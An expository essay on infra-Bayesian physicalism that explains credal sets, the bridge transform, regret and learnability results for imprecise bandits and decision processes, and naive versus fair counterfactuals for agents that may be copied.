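# Learnability of physicalist infra-Bayesian agents and their relation to Cartesian ones

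## Background on Cartesian and physicalist agents

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of agents that treats each agent as a program, which the physical universe may run once, many times or not at all. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Alexander Appel published it in late 2021 in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism: a Formal Theory of Naturalized Induction*. "Naturalized induction" is MIRI's name for the problem of describing an agent that learns about and acts on a world it is part of. Kosoy has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism, though *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) still uses the original name.

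The older theory, which Kosoy and Appel call Cartesian, puts a fixed boundary between the agent and everything else. Much of the interest of the physicalist theory lies in whether it agrees with the Cartesian one in worlds that really have such a boundary, and whether a physicalist agent can learn in the same sense as a Cartesian agent.

### The Cartesian agent

A Cartesian agent stands apart from its environment. Actions go out, observations come in, and nothing else crosses.

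An agent might face a machine with a left button, a right button and a lamp. The agent presses a button, sees whether the lamp lights, and then presses a button again. It has two actions (left and right), two observations (light and dark) and two time steps.

A history is a sequence of actions and observations up to a point where the agent has to act. The machine has five histories, which are the empty history and the four possible first steps, such as left-light or right-dark. A destiny is a sequence that runs to the time horizon. It ends with an action, because no decision depends on what the agent sees afterwards, so the machine has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 destinies. A policy gives an action for every history. With two choices at each of five histories, there are 2⁵ = 32 policies, and many of them differ only in what the agent would do after a first press that it never makes.

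A loss function assigns a number to each destiny, and lower is better. Suppose the left button gives a reward once the lamp is on. The two destinies in which the lamp lights and the agent then presses left have loss 0, and the other six have loss 1.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. A policy and an environment determine a probability distribution over destinies, and so an expected loss. If the lamp lights with probability 1/2 after a left press, the policy of always pressing left has an expected loss of 1/2. A Bayesian agent does not know which environment it faces, so it has a prior, a probability distribution over environments, and picks the policy with the lowest expected loss under that prior. The best-known idealised agent of this sort, AIXI, has a prior that favours environments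 with short descriptions, which formalises Occam's razor.

### Beliefs with a worst case

A Bayesian agent's guarantees generally depend on its prior covering the true environment. A learning problem is non-realizable when the true environment lies outside the agent's hypotheses, as it normally does when the world is complicated.

In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy and Filan discuss an agent that sees one bit a day. The even-numbered bits follow a pattern that is among the agent's hypotheses, but none of its hypotheses describes the odd-numbered ones. If the agent treats the odd bits as fair coin flips when only a third of them are ones, it may fail to settle on the correct pattern for the even bits too. Evidence bears on whole hypotheses, and one that is wrong about the even bits can fit the odd bits better.

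Physicalist infra-Bayesianism builds on infra-Bayesianism, which takes its approach from imprecise probability. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of the single one a Bayesian agent has. It picks the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the set. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected loss is no higher than this worst case. Averaging over the set would lose this guarantee, because it would reduce the set to a single distribution.

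These sets are credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions. For example, an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and at most 25 are red. A distribution over the colour of the next ball can be described by the probability of red, so the credal set is the interval from 0 to 1/4. An agent that loses 1 if the ball is red has a worst-case expected loss of 1/4. An agent that loses 1 if the ball is black has a worst-case expected loss of 1, since there may be no red balls. These two losses add up to 5/4, whereas under any single distribution the two expected losses would add up to 1.

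"Closed" means that the set includes its endpoints, and "convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members. Including the mixtures doesn't change the worst-case expected loss, because a mixture never has a higher expected loss than the worst of the members it combines.

The physicalist theory needs a slightly more general object, called an ultracontribution. A contribution is like a probability distribution, but its total mass can be less than one. An ultracontribution is a non-empty, closed, convex set of contributions that is also downward closed, meaning that if it contains a contribution, it contains every smaller one. In the urn example, a contribution is a pair (r, b), where r is the mass on red and b is the mass on black. The ultracontribution is the set of all pairs of non-negative numbers with r ≤ 1/4 and r + b ≤ 1. Including the smaller contributions doesn't change worst-case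 expectations of non-negative losses, because removing mass never raises an expected loss.

The extra members matter when the agent supposes something. To suppose that the ball is red, the agent keeps only the contributions that put no mass on black. The credal set has no such member, but the ultracontribution has all the pairs (r, 0) with r up to 1/4, and that limit preserves the information that red was at most 25 per cent likely. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory sequence of posts, uses credal sets for most of its length and introduces contributions only in its fifth part, for puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, in which something in the environment predicts what the agent will do.

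A hypothesis for a Cartesian infra-Bayesian agent is a law, which maps the agent's policy to an imprecise belief about destinies. A law is causal when it is equivalent to a set of ordinary environments.

One set of environments for the button machine contains all those in which a left press lights the lamp with probability 1/2 and a right press does so with some probability between 0.4 and 0.9. Pressing left twice has an expected loss of 0.5 in all of them. Pressing right and then left has an expected loss between 0.1 and 0.6, so its worst case is 0.6, and the infra-Bayesian agent starts with left. An agent that averaged evenly over the interval would give a right press a 0.65 probability of lighting the lamp and start with right. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution can lead to a higher expected loss when the true probability for a right press is well above 1/2. Learning theorists measure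 this excess by regret, the agent's loss minus that of the best policy for the hypothesis in question.

Some laws are not causal. Suppose the machine contains a predictor, and after a left press the lamp lights only if the agent would have pressed left at the history right-light. Two policies that both begin with left and differ only at right-light never reach that history, yet the law assigns them different destinies. No set of ordinary environments could do that, because an ordinary environment responds only to presses the agent actually makes.

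### What the boundary costs

Infra-Bayesian laws fix the problem of a truth outside the hypothesis class, but they keep the Cartesian boundary between agent and environment. Kosoy's objection to this boundary starts from how physicists use Occam's razor. They look for simple equations about quantum fields or particles. A Cartesian agent cannot use such a theory alone, because its hypotheses have to be about its own actions and observations. It also needs bridge rules, which translate from the fields to the pixels of its camera and from its motor commands back to the fields. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more bits to write down than the laws of physics.

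Suppose now that someone throws a towel over the camera. "All pixels are black" is a very short description in the agent's own terms, so the hypothesis that the fine-structure constant changes whenever all the pixels go black is barely more complex than ordinary physics. The agent has to take it seriously. A physicist would dismiss it at once, because a law of nature that depends on one camera going dark is extremely complicated to state in terms of fields and particles.

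Evolution and cosmology explain how observers came to exist, and people count this in favour of those theories. A Cartesian agent has no reason to do so, because its own existence is built into the form of every hypothesis it can consider.

Bridge rules add a fixed number of bits to a hypothesis. This may matter little for Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction behind AIXI, because its number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the length of the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learners often do much worse. In their example, an agent must enter an n-digit password and gets no hint from a wrong attempt. The description of the right environment grows in proportion to n, while the time needed to learn it grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ. The example shows that learning time can grow exponentially with description length, but not that the bits added by bridge rules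 have this effect.

### Computations and physical states

The physicalist remedy is to use hypotheses that describe the universe from no particular point of view and have the agent locate itself within that universe. The agent knows its own source code, which any program can obtain through a technique called quining. That code takes a history as input and returns an action. If the universe runs the code on some history, the agent exists in that universe and has been through that history.

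Copies of the code count as different only when their histories differ, so running it twice on the same history counts for no more than running it once. Kosoy doubts that the number of copies with the same history is meaningful. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear how many copies there are when a single server computes every byte twice to guard against cosmic rays, or when it has thicker wires.

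All this depends on a precise definition of when the universe runs a program. The definition starts with a finite list of programs and a finite set of possible outputs. A computational universe assigns an output to every program on the list, and Γ is the set of all computational universes. For two programs that each return 0 or 1, Γ has four elements. Most elements assign a wrong output to at least one program, but an agent that has not done the computations cannot tell which elements these are. Programs that never halt are also assigned outputs, which is harmless because no observation could contradict them.

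The list must include the agent's own code applied to each history. If it includes nothing else, an element of Γ is a policy, and for the button machine Γ has 32 elements.

A second set, Φ, contains the possible states of the physical universe, each a complete description across space and time. Different hypotheses may use different sets Φ, such as one made of atoms and another of quantum fields. A physicalist hypothesis is an ultracontribution on Γ × Φ, the set of pairs of a computational universe and a physical state, in which at least one member has a total mass of exactly one. The belief must be joint to represent how computations and physics are related. For example, someone may be certain that a screen will show a program's output without knowing what number the program will print.

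To express which computations the physical state settles, let α be the subset of Γ containing the computational universes that the state leaves open. The true computational universe y must be in α. Kosoy and Appel write elΓ for the set of all pairs (y, α) with y in α, and a physicalist agent's loss is a function on these pairs. The loss is not defined on Φ because the agent's idea of a physical state changes from one hypothesis to the next.

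Ogren explains α with the calculation 7 × 9. If the answer is 63 in every member of α, the computation is realised, meaning that the universe counts as running it. If the answer is 16 in one member and 42 in another, nothing in the physical world depends on the answer, and nobody has worked out 7 × 9 on a working calculator or in their head. In an intermediate case, α might consist of the computational universes in which two programs have equal outputs, so that the physical state determines that the outputs match but not what they are.

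### The bridge transform

The bridge transform derives α, which is not part of a physicalist hypothesis. Given a hypothesis Θ on Γ × Φ, it produces an ultracontribution Br(Θ) on triples (y, α, x), where x is a physical state. A contribution θ on such triples belongs to Br(Θ) exactly when it meets two conditions.

1. θ puts mass only on triples in which y is in α.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ. Replace y by s(y) in every triple, delete the mass on triples where s(y) is not in α, and then forget α. The result must be a member of Θ.

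In symbols, with the subscripts left out, the second condition is

pr(χ((s × id)∗θ)) ∈ Θ for every s : Γ → Γ,

where (s × id)∗ moves the mass, χ deletes what has fallen outside elΓ, and pr forgets α.

The second condition is based on the idea that if the physical state leaves all of α open, then replacing the true computational universe with another member of α, while keeping the physical state fixed, should give a combination that the hypothesis already permits.

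Suppose a single program can output 0 or 1, so that Γ = {0, 1}, and let the physical state be the digit on a screen. elΓ has four pairs. The universe runs the program in (0, {0}) and (1, {1}), but not in (0, {0, 1}) and (1, {0, 1}).

Suppose first that the screen works. The agent has no idea what the program returns but is sure that the screen will show it, so Θ consists of all contributions on two combinations: output 0 with screen 0, and output 1 with screen 1. To test whether the program could be unrealised, consider a candidate with some mass on the triple (0, {0, 1}, screen 0). If s sends everything to 1, the triple becomes (1, {0, 1}, screen 0), which is not deleted because 1 is in {0, 1}. Forgetting α then leaves mass on output 1 with screen 0. Θ excludes that combination, so the candidate fails.

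The next candidate is (0, {0}, screen 0). The same s turns it into (1, {0}, screen 0), and the mass disappears because 1 is not in {0}. This leaves the zero contribution, which belongs to every ultracontribution. The other three functions from Γ to Γ don't rule out the candidate either, so it passes. All the mass in Br(Θ) is on triples in which the program runs.

Suppose the screen is broken and shows 0 whatever the program returns. Θ then consists of all contributions on output 0 with screen 0 and output 1 with screen 0. The triple (0, {0, 1}, screen 0) now passes, because swapping the output gives a combination that Θ permits. The program may therefore be unrealised, with up to the full mass of one.

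But the triple (0, {0}, screen 0) also passes, by the same deletion as before. The transform can rule out that a program is idle, but never that it is running. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a closer look at the universe might always reveal some small feature that depends on the program. This asymmetry is also the source of the theory's monotonicity principle, which requires that running more computations never increase the agent's loss.

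A noisy screen falls between these two cases. If it shows the correct digit with probability 0.8, the two distributions over the digit, one for each output, are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and they overlap by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap equals the largest mass that Br(Θ) allows for "not running", so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.6.

The agent uses the same comparison to locate itself in the universe. To check whether it enters a red room under a given hypothesis, it considers two possible outputs of its own code when the input is the red room, raising the left hand or raising the right. If the physical universe would look different in the two cases, then under that hypothesis the universe runs the code on that input, and the agent should expect to see a red room.

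### Why single probabilities fail

In each of these examples the agent was completely ignorant of the program's output, and the construction depends on this kind of imprecision. If the agent in the broken-screen example instead has a precise belief that the output is 0 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, then Θ contains this one distribution and everything below it.

Let a member of Br(Θ) have mass m on triples where the program is not running, mass r₀ on (0, {0}, screen 0) and mass r₁ on (1, {1}, screen 0). The function that sends everything to 0 puts mass m + r₀ on output 0, where Θ allows at most p, so m + r₀ ≤ p. Likewise, the function that sends everything to 1 gives m + r₁ ≤ 1 − p. Adding the two inequalities shows that the total mass, m + r₀ + r₁, is at most 1 − m. A full probability distribution in Br(Θ) has total mass one, so it must have m = 0. The program is then certain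 to be running, even though nothing in the physical world depends on its output. If the agent is sure of the answer, so that p is 0 or 1, then m must be zero in every member, including those with total mass below one.

When an agent's beliefs are precise, practically every program counts as running, so the transform no longer separates the programs on which the physical world depends from the rest. An agent that is part of the universe would also have difficulty forming precise beliefs, because it cannot contain a complete description of something larger than itself. Its problem is therefore non-realizable.

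Precise beliefs also spoil the agent's choice between policies. To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its own code follows that policy and keeps only the contributions that fit. If it was already certain that it would press left, then supposing that it presses right leaves only the zero contribution. This has an expected loss of 0, the best possible score on the button machine, so pressing right looks perfect only because the agent had ruled it out. Infra-Bayesians call such a falsely perfect outcome "Nirvana". An agent that starts out ignorant of its own behaviour avoids it, because every policy then keeps contributions of full mass. Kosoy and Appel restrict the supposition further by using what they call fair counterfactuals, which impose a policy only on histories that the agent actually experienced while its computer was working correctly.

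## What learning means for a Cartesian infra-Bayesian agent

In learning theory, an agent has learnt when it does almost as well as it would have if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. The Cartesian infra-Bayesian theory has a precise version of this standard and theorems about when an agent can meet it. A physicalist theory would have to match these results in worlds where the agent is in fact separate from its environment.

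### Regret against a law

The button machine stops after two presses, which leaves no time to learn anything. Suppose instead that the agent acts indefinitely and that round t brings a loss ℓ(t) between 0 and 1. Its total loss is

L = (1 − γ)(ℓ(0) + γℓ(1) + γ²ℓ(2) + …),

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the total in the same range. The first thousand rounds carry 63 per cent of the weight when γ is 0.999, but only 0.1 per cent when γ is 0.999999. An agent with γ close to one can therefore afford a long period of exploration. Some theorists use a fixed number of rounds instead and add up the losses, in which case the agent can afford more exploration as the horizon grows.

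Let V(π, Λ) be the worst-case expected loss of a policy π under a law Λ, which is the largest expected loss under any distribution in Λ(π). The regret of π against Λ is

Reg(π, Λ) = V(π, Λ) − min V(π′, Λ),

with the minimum taken over all policies π′. Both terms are worst cases. It helps to imagine an adversary who knows the agent's whole policy and picks the most harmful behaviour that the law permits. Infra-Bayesians call this adversary Murphy.

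The earlier law for the button machine puts the probability that a right press lights the lamp between 0.4 and 0.9. Under this law, pressing left twice has a regret of 0, and pressing right and then left has a regret of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If a right press in fact lights the lamp with probability 0.9, the agent that presses left does worse than it could have. This shortfall does not count as regret against the law, because no policy can guarantee better than 0.5 under it.

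The shortfall does count if the agent's hypotheses also include a narrower law, such as one that puts the probability for a right press between 0.8 and 0.9. Both laws are then true. Under the narrower law, an agent that presses right first has a loss of at most 0.2, so pressing left has a regret of 0.3. An agent with low regret on every law in its class must do about as well as the most favourable true law guarantees.

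### Learnability

A class of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret against every law in the class goes to zero as γ approaches one. The policy for a given γ can't depend on which law is true. With a fixed horizon of N rounds, total regret divided by N must instead go to zero as N grows.

This definition concerns per-hypothesis regret, and it lets the agent take much longer to learn some laws than others. Uniform regret is the largest regret over the whole class, and making it vanish can be much harder. In a variant of the earlier password example, the password may have any number of digits, and the agent loses 1 every round until it enters the right one and nothing afterwards. An agent that tries all passwords in order of length finds any given one after a finite number of rounds, so its regret against each hypothesis vanishes. But if only about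 a million rounds matter, it can try at most a million of the hundred million eight-digit passwords, while an agent that knew the password would need only a few rounds. However close γ is to one, there is some length at which a password is short enough to enter but there are too many passwords to search, so the uniform regret stays near 1.

Bayesian regret is the average regret under a prior probability distribution over the laws. If the prior gives a law probability 0.01, the regret against that law is at most 100 times the Bayesian regret. So for a countable class in which every law has positive probability, per-hypothesis regret vanishes whenever Bayesian regret does. The converse also holds, because some finite set of laws has total probability as close to 1 as we like, and the regret against each law in that set goes to zero. The other laws add little to the average, since their total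 probability is small and regret never exceeds 1.

A policy is infra-Bayes-optimal if it minimises the prior-weighted average of V(π, Λ). Such a policy also minimises Bayesian regret, because the two quantities differ by an amount that doesn't depend on the policy. If a countable class is learnable, some family of policies has vanishing Bayesian regret. The optimal policies have regret at least as low, so they learn the class too.

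Laws exist because the agent could not put probabilities on outcomes, so putting probabilities on laws may need a justification. One is that the prior expresses how much regret is acceptable on each law. Complicated laws take longer to learn, and a lower prior probability gives their regret less weight. An agent can also have an imprecise prior, which is a set of distributions over laws. The resulting measure of regret includes both the Bayesian and the uniform kind as special cases.

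### Two environments that no agent can learn

Even some classes of only two environments are not learnable. One such class consists of environments E and F. In E, a first move of X sends the agent permanently to heaven, where it loses 0 in every round, and any other first move sends it permanently to hell, where it loses 1 in every round. In F, the destinations are swapped.

Suppose the agent plays X with probability p. Its expected loss is 1 − p in E and p in F. The best policy for each environment has a loss of 0, so these are also the agent's regrets. They add up to 1 for every p and every γ, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the agent observes which environment it is in only after it has made the only move that affects its loss.

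This is a trap. Infra-Bayesian agents face it just as ordinary ones do, because each environment is also a law, one that leaves the adversary no choice. An agent could instead treat both environments as possibilities within a single law. If it has a coin that the adversary cannot predict, its best policy is to toss the coin, which gives a worst-case loss of 1/2. Its regret against the combined law is then 0, but only because no policy can guarantee a loss below 1/2, and the agent still goes to hell half the time.

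Neither ordinary nor infra-Bayesian learning theory explains well how to act when there may be traps, and the same problem arises for physicalist agents. Most theorems avoid it by assuming that mistakes are reversible. For example, if hell lasted only a thousand rounds, the agent could try X once, see what happened, and have vanishing regret in both environments.

Kosoy has proved a general learnability result for laws with finitely many hidden states. In each state, the agent's action determines a credal set, from which the adversary picks the distribution of the next state. The agent doesn't see the state itself, only an observation that depends on it. Any class of such laws is learnable if, in every law, the agent has some way of getting from each state to every other with probability one, whatever the adversary does.

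### Bandits with imprecise arms

A bandit is a simpler setting without traps. In each round the agent chooses an action, called an arm, and sees an outcome. In an ordinary stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed probability distribution over outcomes. In an imprecise bandit, each arm has a fixed credal set, and the adversary may pick a different distribution from it each round, based on everything that has happened so far.

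With finitely many arms, a simple rule is enough for learning. The agent mostly plays the arm with the lowest average loss so far, and keeps trying the others with a frequency that falls towards zero. The adversary can make a bad arm look good for a while only by keeping the losses on it low. Once the adversary stops, the arm's average loss rises and the agent switches.

This rule does not work when there are infinitely many arms. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, showed that an agent can still learn if the credal sets depend on the arm in a regular way. In one example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. People from one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown, while the split between the two varies with the weather, the films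 and the lights. A stochastic bandit cannot represent the changing split. Standard methods for adversarial bandits don't apply either, because they need the reward to vary regularly with the arm, and drivers may change their habits abruptly when a light gets slightly longer.

The thesis uses rewards, so higher is better and the worst case is a minimum. Regret over N rounds is N times the best worst-case reward per round under the true hypothesis, minus the lowest expected total to which an adversary could hold the agent. The main theorem has four assumptions:

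1. Each credal set restricts only the expected value of the outcome. An outcome can have many components, so this can include restrictions on such things as the variance of the reward.
2. The restrictions are linear equations, not inequalities.
3. The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply with it.
4. A hypothesis is a point in a compact subset of a finite-dimensional vector space, and the coefficients of the equations depend linearly on it.

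The algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of hypotheses it has not ruled out. It picks the hypothesis whose best arm has the highest worst-case reward and plays that arm until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set substantially. It then discards the hypotheses that fit the average badly and picks again. This optimism is safe because, if the chosen hypothesis is wrong, either the agent still gets the worst-case reward it predicted or the outcomes fall short and count against the hypothesis.

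Kosoy proved that the expected regret of IUCB is at most of order

R · S⁻¹ · D² · W^(5/6) · √N,

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with N as a power. D is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W is the number of independent equations. R measures the size of the hypotheses in a norm based on their predictions, and can be large when the parametrisation is badly conditioned. S is the sine of an angle between the set that the equations define and the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. It is small when the two are nearly tangent, so that a slight error in the equations can move the credal set a long way. Since total regret grows as √N, average regret per round falls as 1/√N, and halving it takes four times as many rounds. When the hypotheses are separated by a positive gap, in the sense that one cannot recommend a suboptimal arm without making distinctly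 different predictions about it, total regret grows only as the logarithm of N.

The thesis also gives lower bounds on regret that hold for every algorithm, which show that some dependence on D, R and S is unavoidable, although the exact powers remain open. The lower bound for S also explains the ban on inequalities. In a family of examples where the equations behave almost like inequalities, regret grows at least as fast as N to the power (d − 3)/(d − 1), where d is the dimension of the space that contains the arms. This power is 0.9 for d = 21 and approaches one as d grows, so no single power below one bounds regret in all dimensions. An agent that knows only that some quantity is at least so large may therefore learn very slowly, even when its hypotheses have a simple description.

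### A general theory of regret bounds

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, asked which classes of imprecise hypotheses an agent can learn, without assuming that they are linear. A model M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a, and the true environment may pick any distribution from that set in each round, depending on the whole history. The regret of an algorithm against M over T rounds is

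REG = max (T · v(M) − expected total reward),

where v(M) is the best worst-case reward per round under M, and the maximum is over all environments consistent with M. A class is learnable, in their sense, if some algorithm has a regret of at most order T^p on every model in it, for a single power p below one. This is a uniform standard with a rate, so it is more demanding than the definition with γ.

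Their theory extends the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary probabilistic models. A good algorithm should either earn about as much as the true model guarantees or gather information about which model is true. The coefficient measures how far it may have to fall short of both. At each step, the algorithm has an estimate of the environment and chooses a mix of actions, under which some models would be hard to tell apart from the estimate. The coefficient is the largest gap between the reward that one of these models guarantees and the reward that the estimate predicts, when the algorithm chooses its mix of actions to make this gap as small as possible.

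For imprecise models, "hard to tell apart" cannot be symmetric. If one credal set contains another, any outcomes that fit the smaller set also fit the larger one, but not the other way round. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure the distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ by taking the member of Ψ that is hardest to approximate and finding the closest member of Φ to it. The distance is zero whenever Ψ lies inside Φ. They also replace the sharp cutoff for closeness with a gradual one, which gives what they call the fuzzy coefficient, dec(ε), where ε is the permitted distance. Their algorithm has a regret of at most

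2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here β bounds the total inaccuracy of the algorithm's estimates, α bounds their total optimism, and δ is the probability that these bounds fail. Imprecise models need a separate α because accurate estimates can still be very optimistic, which cannot happen with ordinary models. Suppose that under a true model an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is always 0.8, and the estimate stays at 0.9. The estimate agrees perfectly with the model, but the agent receives 0.1 less than predicted every time it pulls the arm.

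The algorithm controls both errors by taking its estimates from a simulated prediction market. Each model has a bettor who makes money if the model is true and the market's predictions contradict it. An additional, pessimistic bettor makes money whenever the market expects too much reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then keep winning, so neither error can persist. For a finite class, β grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, and doubling the class adds about 0.7 to it. The bound on α grows as √T.

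A class is learnable if dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm achieves a regret of order T^p with p below one. These results often leave the exact growth rate of regret uncertain. For instance, when dec(ε) shrinks as the square root of ε, the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2), ignoring the contribution of estimation errors.

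For the linear bandits of the 2024 thesis, the new bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis space instead of its square. The other application is to robust Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between visible states and an adversary picks each transition from a credal set. The process has S states and A actions and restarts after each episode of H steps, so a mistake cannot trap the agent beyond the end of its episode. Appel and Kosoy get a regret of order H√(S³AT) over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors, under a condition that limits the total reward in an episode. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. However, the new bound grows faster with the number of states.

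These results are about how much experience an agent needs, not how much computation. The algorithm for robust decision processes is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret that grows as √T with a coefficient polynomial in H, S and A. So an idealised Cartesian agent can learn these classes, but the proofs don't give a practical method.

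### The hot stove

A regret bound is only as strong as the guarantees provided by the true laws in the class. If those guarantees are weak, the agent can satisfy the bound while doing something plainly foolish.

Suppose that action Y incurs a loss of 1 and action X incurs none, while an observation of 1 adds a loss of 10 and an observation of 0 adds none. The actions have no effect on the observations, so the agent should always play X. Consider the policy that plays Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and plays X forever after the first deviation. Suppose also that the agent's class consists of imprecise bandits, each of which restricts the probability of a 1 to some interval. If the interval stops short of 1, the alternating pattern soon breaks, and the policy loses very little by having played Y. If the interval includes 1, the adversary can show a 1 in every round, for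 a loss of 10 per round. The alternating pattern gives an average loss of only 6 per round, 5 from the observations and 1 from Y, so the adversary has no reason to choose it. The policy therefore has low regret on every law in the class, but it plays Y forever if the observations happen to alternate.

A richer class rules this policy out. The law "every other observation is 0, and the rest are unrestricted" guarantees an average loss of 5, so the policy has a regret of 1 against it. The law need not describe the world completely. Suppose a similar policy plays Y for as long as the observations are 1 at exactly the square-free positions, those not divisible by any square larger than 1. A law that says only that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0 leaves two thirds of the positions free and guarantees an average loss of about 6.67. About 61 per cent of positions are square-free, so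 the policy's average loss on this pattern is about 7.08 and its regret is about 0.41. A learner with this law in its class therefore cannot have the defect. A partial description does not give an ordinary Bayesian learner the same guarantee.

The hot-stove objection is that this protection may lapse even for a lesson the agent has already learnt. Suppose an agent has touched a hot stove many times and knows that it burns. A burn adds a loss of 1 a day, and the agent's law about the stove allows losses of up to 10 a day from everything else. Under this law, an agent that leaves the stove alone is guaranteed to lose no more than 10 a day. If everything else in fact brings a loss of only 2 a day, an agent that touches the stove every day loses 3, which is still far below 10. The policy "touch the stove whenever other losses have averaged less than 5 a day" has essentially no regret against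 the law, because an adversary trying to do the most harm will never keep other losses that low. The agent therefore loses its guarantee against burning its hand because of good luck unrelated to the stove.

Adding laws that limit the unexplained losses, such as "the stove burns, and everything else causes an average loss of at most 2 a day", may not fix the problem, because the average has to be over some period. If each law uses a fixed number of days, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad days can violate all of them. If the period is the agent's whole life, the law has to depend on γ, and classes of such laws may not be learnable. For example, under one such law, the stove might turn things to gold after it has burnt the agent for half the agent's effective lifetime. The agent could test this only by being burnt for half its life, however long it lives.

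Kosoy accepts that a regret bound doesn't forbid touching the stove, but replies that a natural learning algorithm wouldn't do it. Such an algorithm, of which IUCB is an example, picks a hypothesis that is plausible given what it has seen and follows a policy that is optimal for that hypothesis. It would touch the stove only if doing so were optimal under some plausible hypothesis. The reply holds only if the algorithm chooses sensibly among optimal policies, since the foolish policy above is also optimal in the worst case.

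Kosoy looked for a stronger criterion that would exclude such policies but ran into a difficulty. Suppose an agent prefers observation p to observation q, and action b incurs slightly more loss than action a. Under complete ignorance, always playing a is optimal, but so is playing b after each p and a otherwise, because in the worst case p never appears. The second policy seems wasteful, but it is hard to exclude because in some possible worlds playing b brings about p, which may be worth the extra loss. Kosoy tentatively concludes that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, since it can never be certain that doing so has no hidden benefit.

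This reply answers only part of the objection. Every learner has to explore, and some exploration hurts, but the agent in the example touches the stove because the weather is good, not to explore. Its regret bound allows it to keep doing so. Kosoy's argument is a reason to trust particular algorithms, whereas the learnability theorems apply to any policy with low regret, including this agent's.

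## How a physicalist agent's policy and source code are scored

Kosoy and Appel's 2021 article defines two scores for physicalist agents, though it contains no regret bound for them. A policy's loss measures how well the policy does under the agent's prior. A program's physicalist intelligence measures how rarely a policy drawn at random would do as well as the program's own.

Computing either score requires supposing that the agent's program follows some policy, which may not be its actual policy. Kosoy and Appel considered two ways to do this.

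### Imposing a policy on every input

Let G be the agent's program, and let G(h, y) be the action that it returns on the history h according to the computational universe y. The naive counterfactual for a policy π keeps only the pairs in which G follows π on every input:

Cnaive(π) = all pairs (y, α) in elΓ with G(h, y) = π(h) for every history h.

The agent then takes the worst expected loss among the contributions that fit. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory recommends much the same thing. Under that theory, an agent chooses a whole policy in advance, and its choice determines what its program does wherever the program runs.

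The difficulty is that someone might run the program on a history that never happened. Suppose there are two possible worlds, A and B. In both, the agent can look at a lamp twice at no cost and must then press left or right. In A the lamp is on both times, and pressing right costs 1. In B the lamp is off both times, and pressing left costs 1/2. Someone in B has also started a copy of the agent directly with the memory of having seen the lamp on twice, and a left press by this copy costs another 1/2. (A physicalist loss depends on computations, so these costs stand for programs that the agent wants the universe to run and that a wrong press prevents from running.)

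Without the copy, the agent could look at the lamp, press the correct button and have no regret in either world. With the copy, the policy must give a single action for the memory of two lights. If that action is left, the loss in B is at least 1/2, and if it is right, the loss in A is 1. In each case another policy would have a loss of 0 in that world, so no policy has low regret in both. Looking more often doesn't help, because the copy in B could start with a longer false memory.

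An agent that gives A a probability of 0.2 will ignore the lamp and press right even after seeing it on twice. Always pressing right has an expected loss of 0.2, while pressing left after two lights and right otherwise has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4. More generally, as Kosoy explained in her interview with Filan, an agent that can't rely on its memories can't learn anything from them with certainty.

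### The fair counterfactual

Kosoy and Appel therefore impose the policy only on histories that the agent has actually experienced. For each pair (y, α), let H(y, α) be the set of histories h that meet two conditions.

1. Whenever h contains an earlier history g followed by an action a, G returns a on g in every computational universe in α.
2. Some destiny that begins with h is consistent with y.

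The fair counterfactual is then

Cfair(π) = all pairs (y, α) in elΓ with G(h, y) = π(h) for every h in H(y, α).

Agreement across α means that the universe has run G on g, so condition 1 requires that the universe ran the agent at every earlier step and that the agent chose the actions it remembers. A copy that remembers taking an action the agent would never take fails this condition, even if the universe ran the agent at every earlier step.

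The copy in world B also fails it. The universe runs G on the memory of two lights but never on the memory of one light, so α leaves open what the agent would have done after the first. The policy no longer applies to the copy, and the agent treats the copy's press as something outside its control. Since the agent is completely ignorant of that press, it assumes the worst, and every policy now has a loss of at least 1/2 in B. Pressing left after two lights and right after two darks has a loss of 0 in A and 1/2 in B. No policy can guarantee less in either world, so the regret is 0 in both. If A has a probability of 0.2, this policy has an expected loss of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for always pressing right, so the agent responds to the lamp.

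The fair counterfactual makes learning possible here by leaving out a real effect of the agent's choice. The copy runs the same code, so if that code always pressed right, the copy would too, and the true expected loss would be 0.2. A defender of the naive counterfactual could reasonably say that the agent should take this into account. Kosoy and Appel justify leaving it out by arguing that no learning guarantee is possible otherwise.

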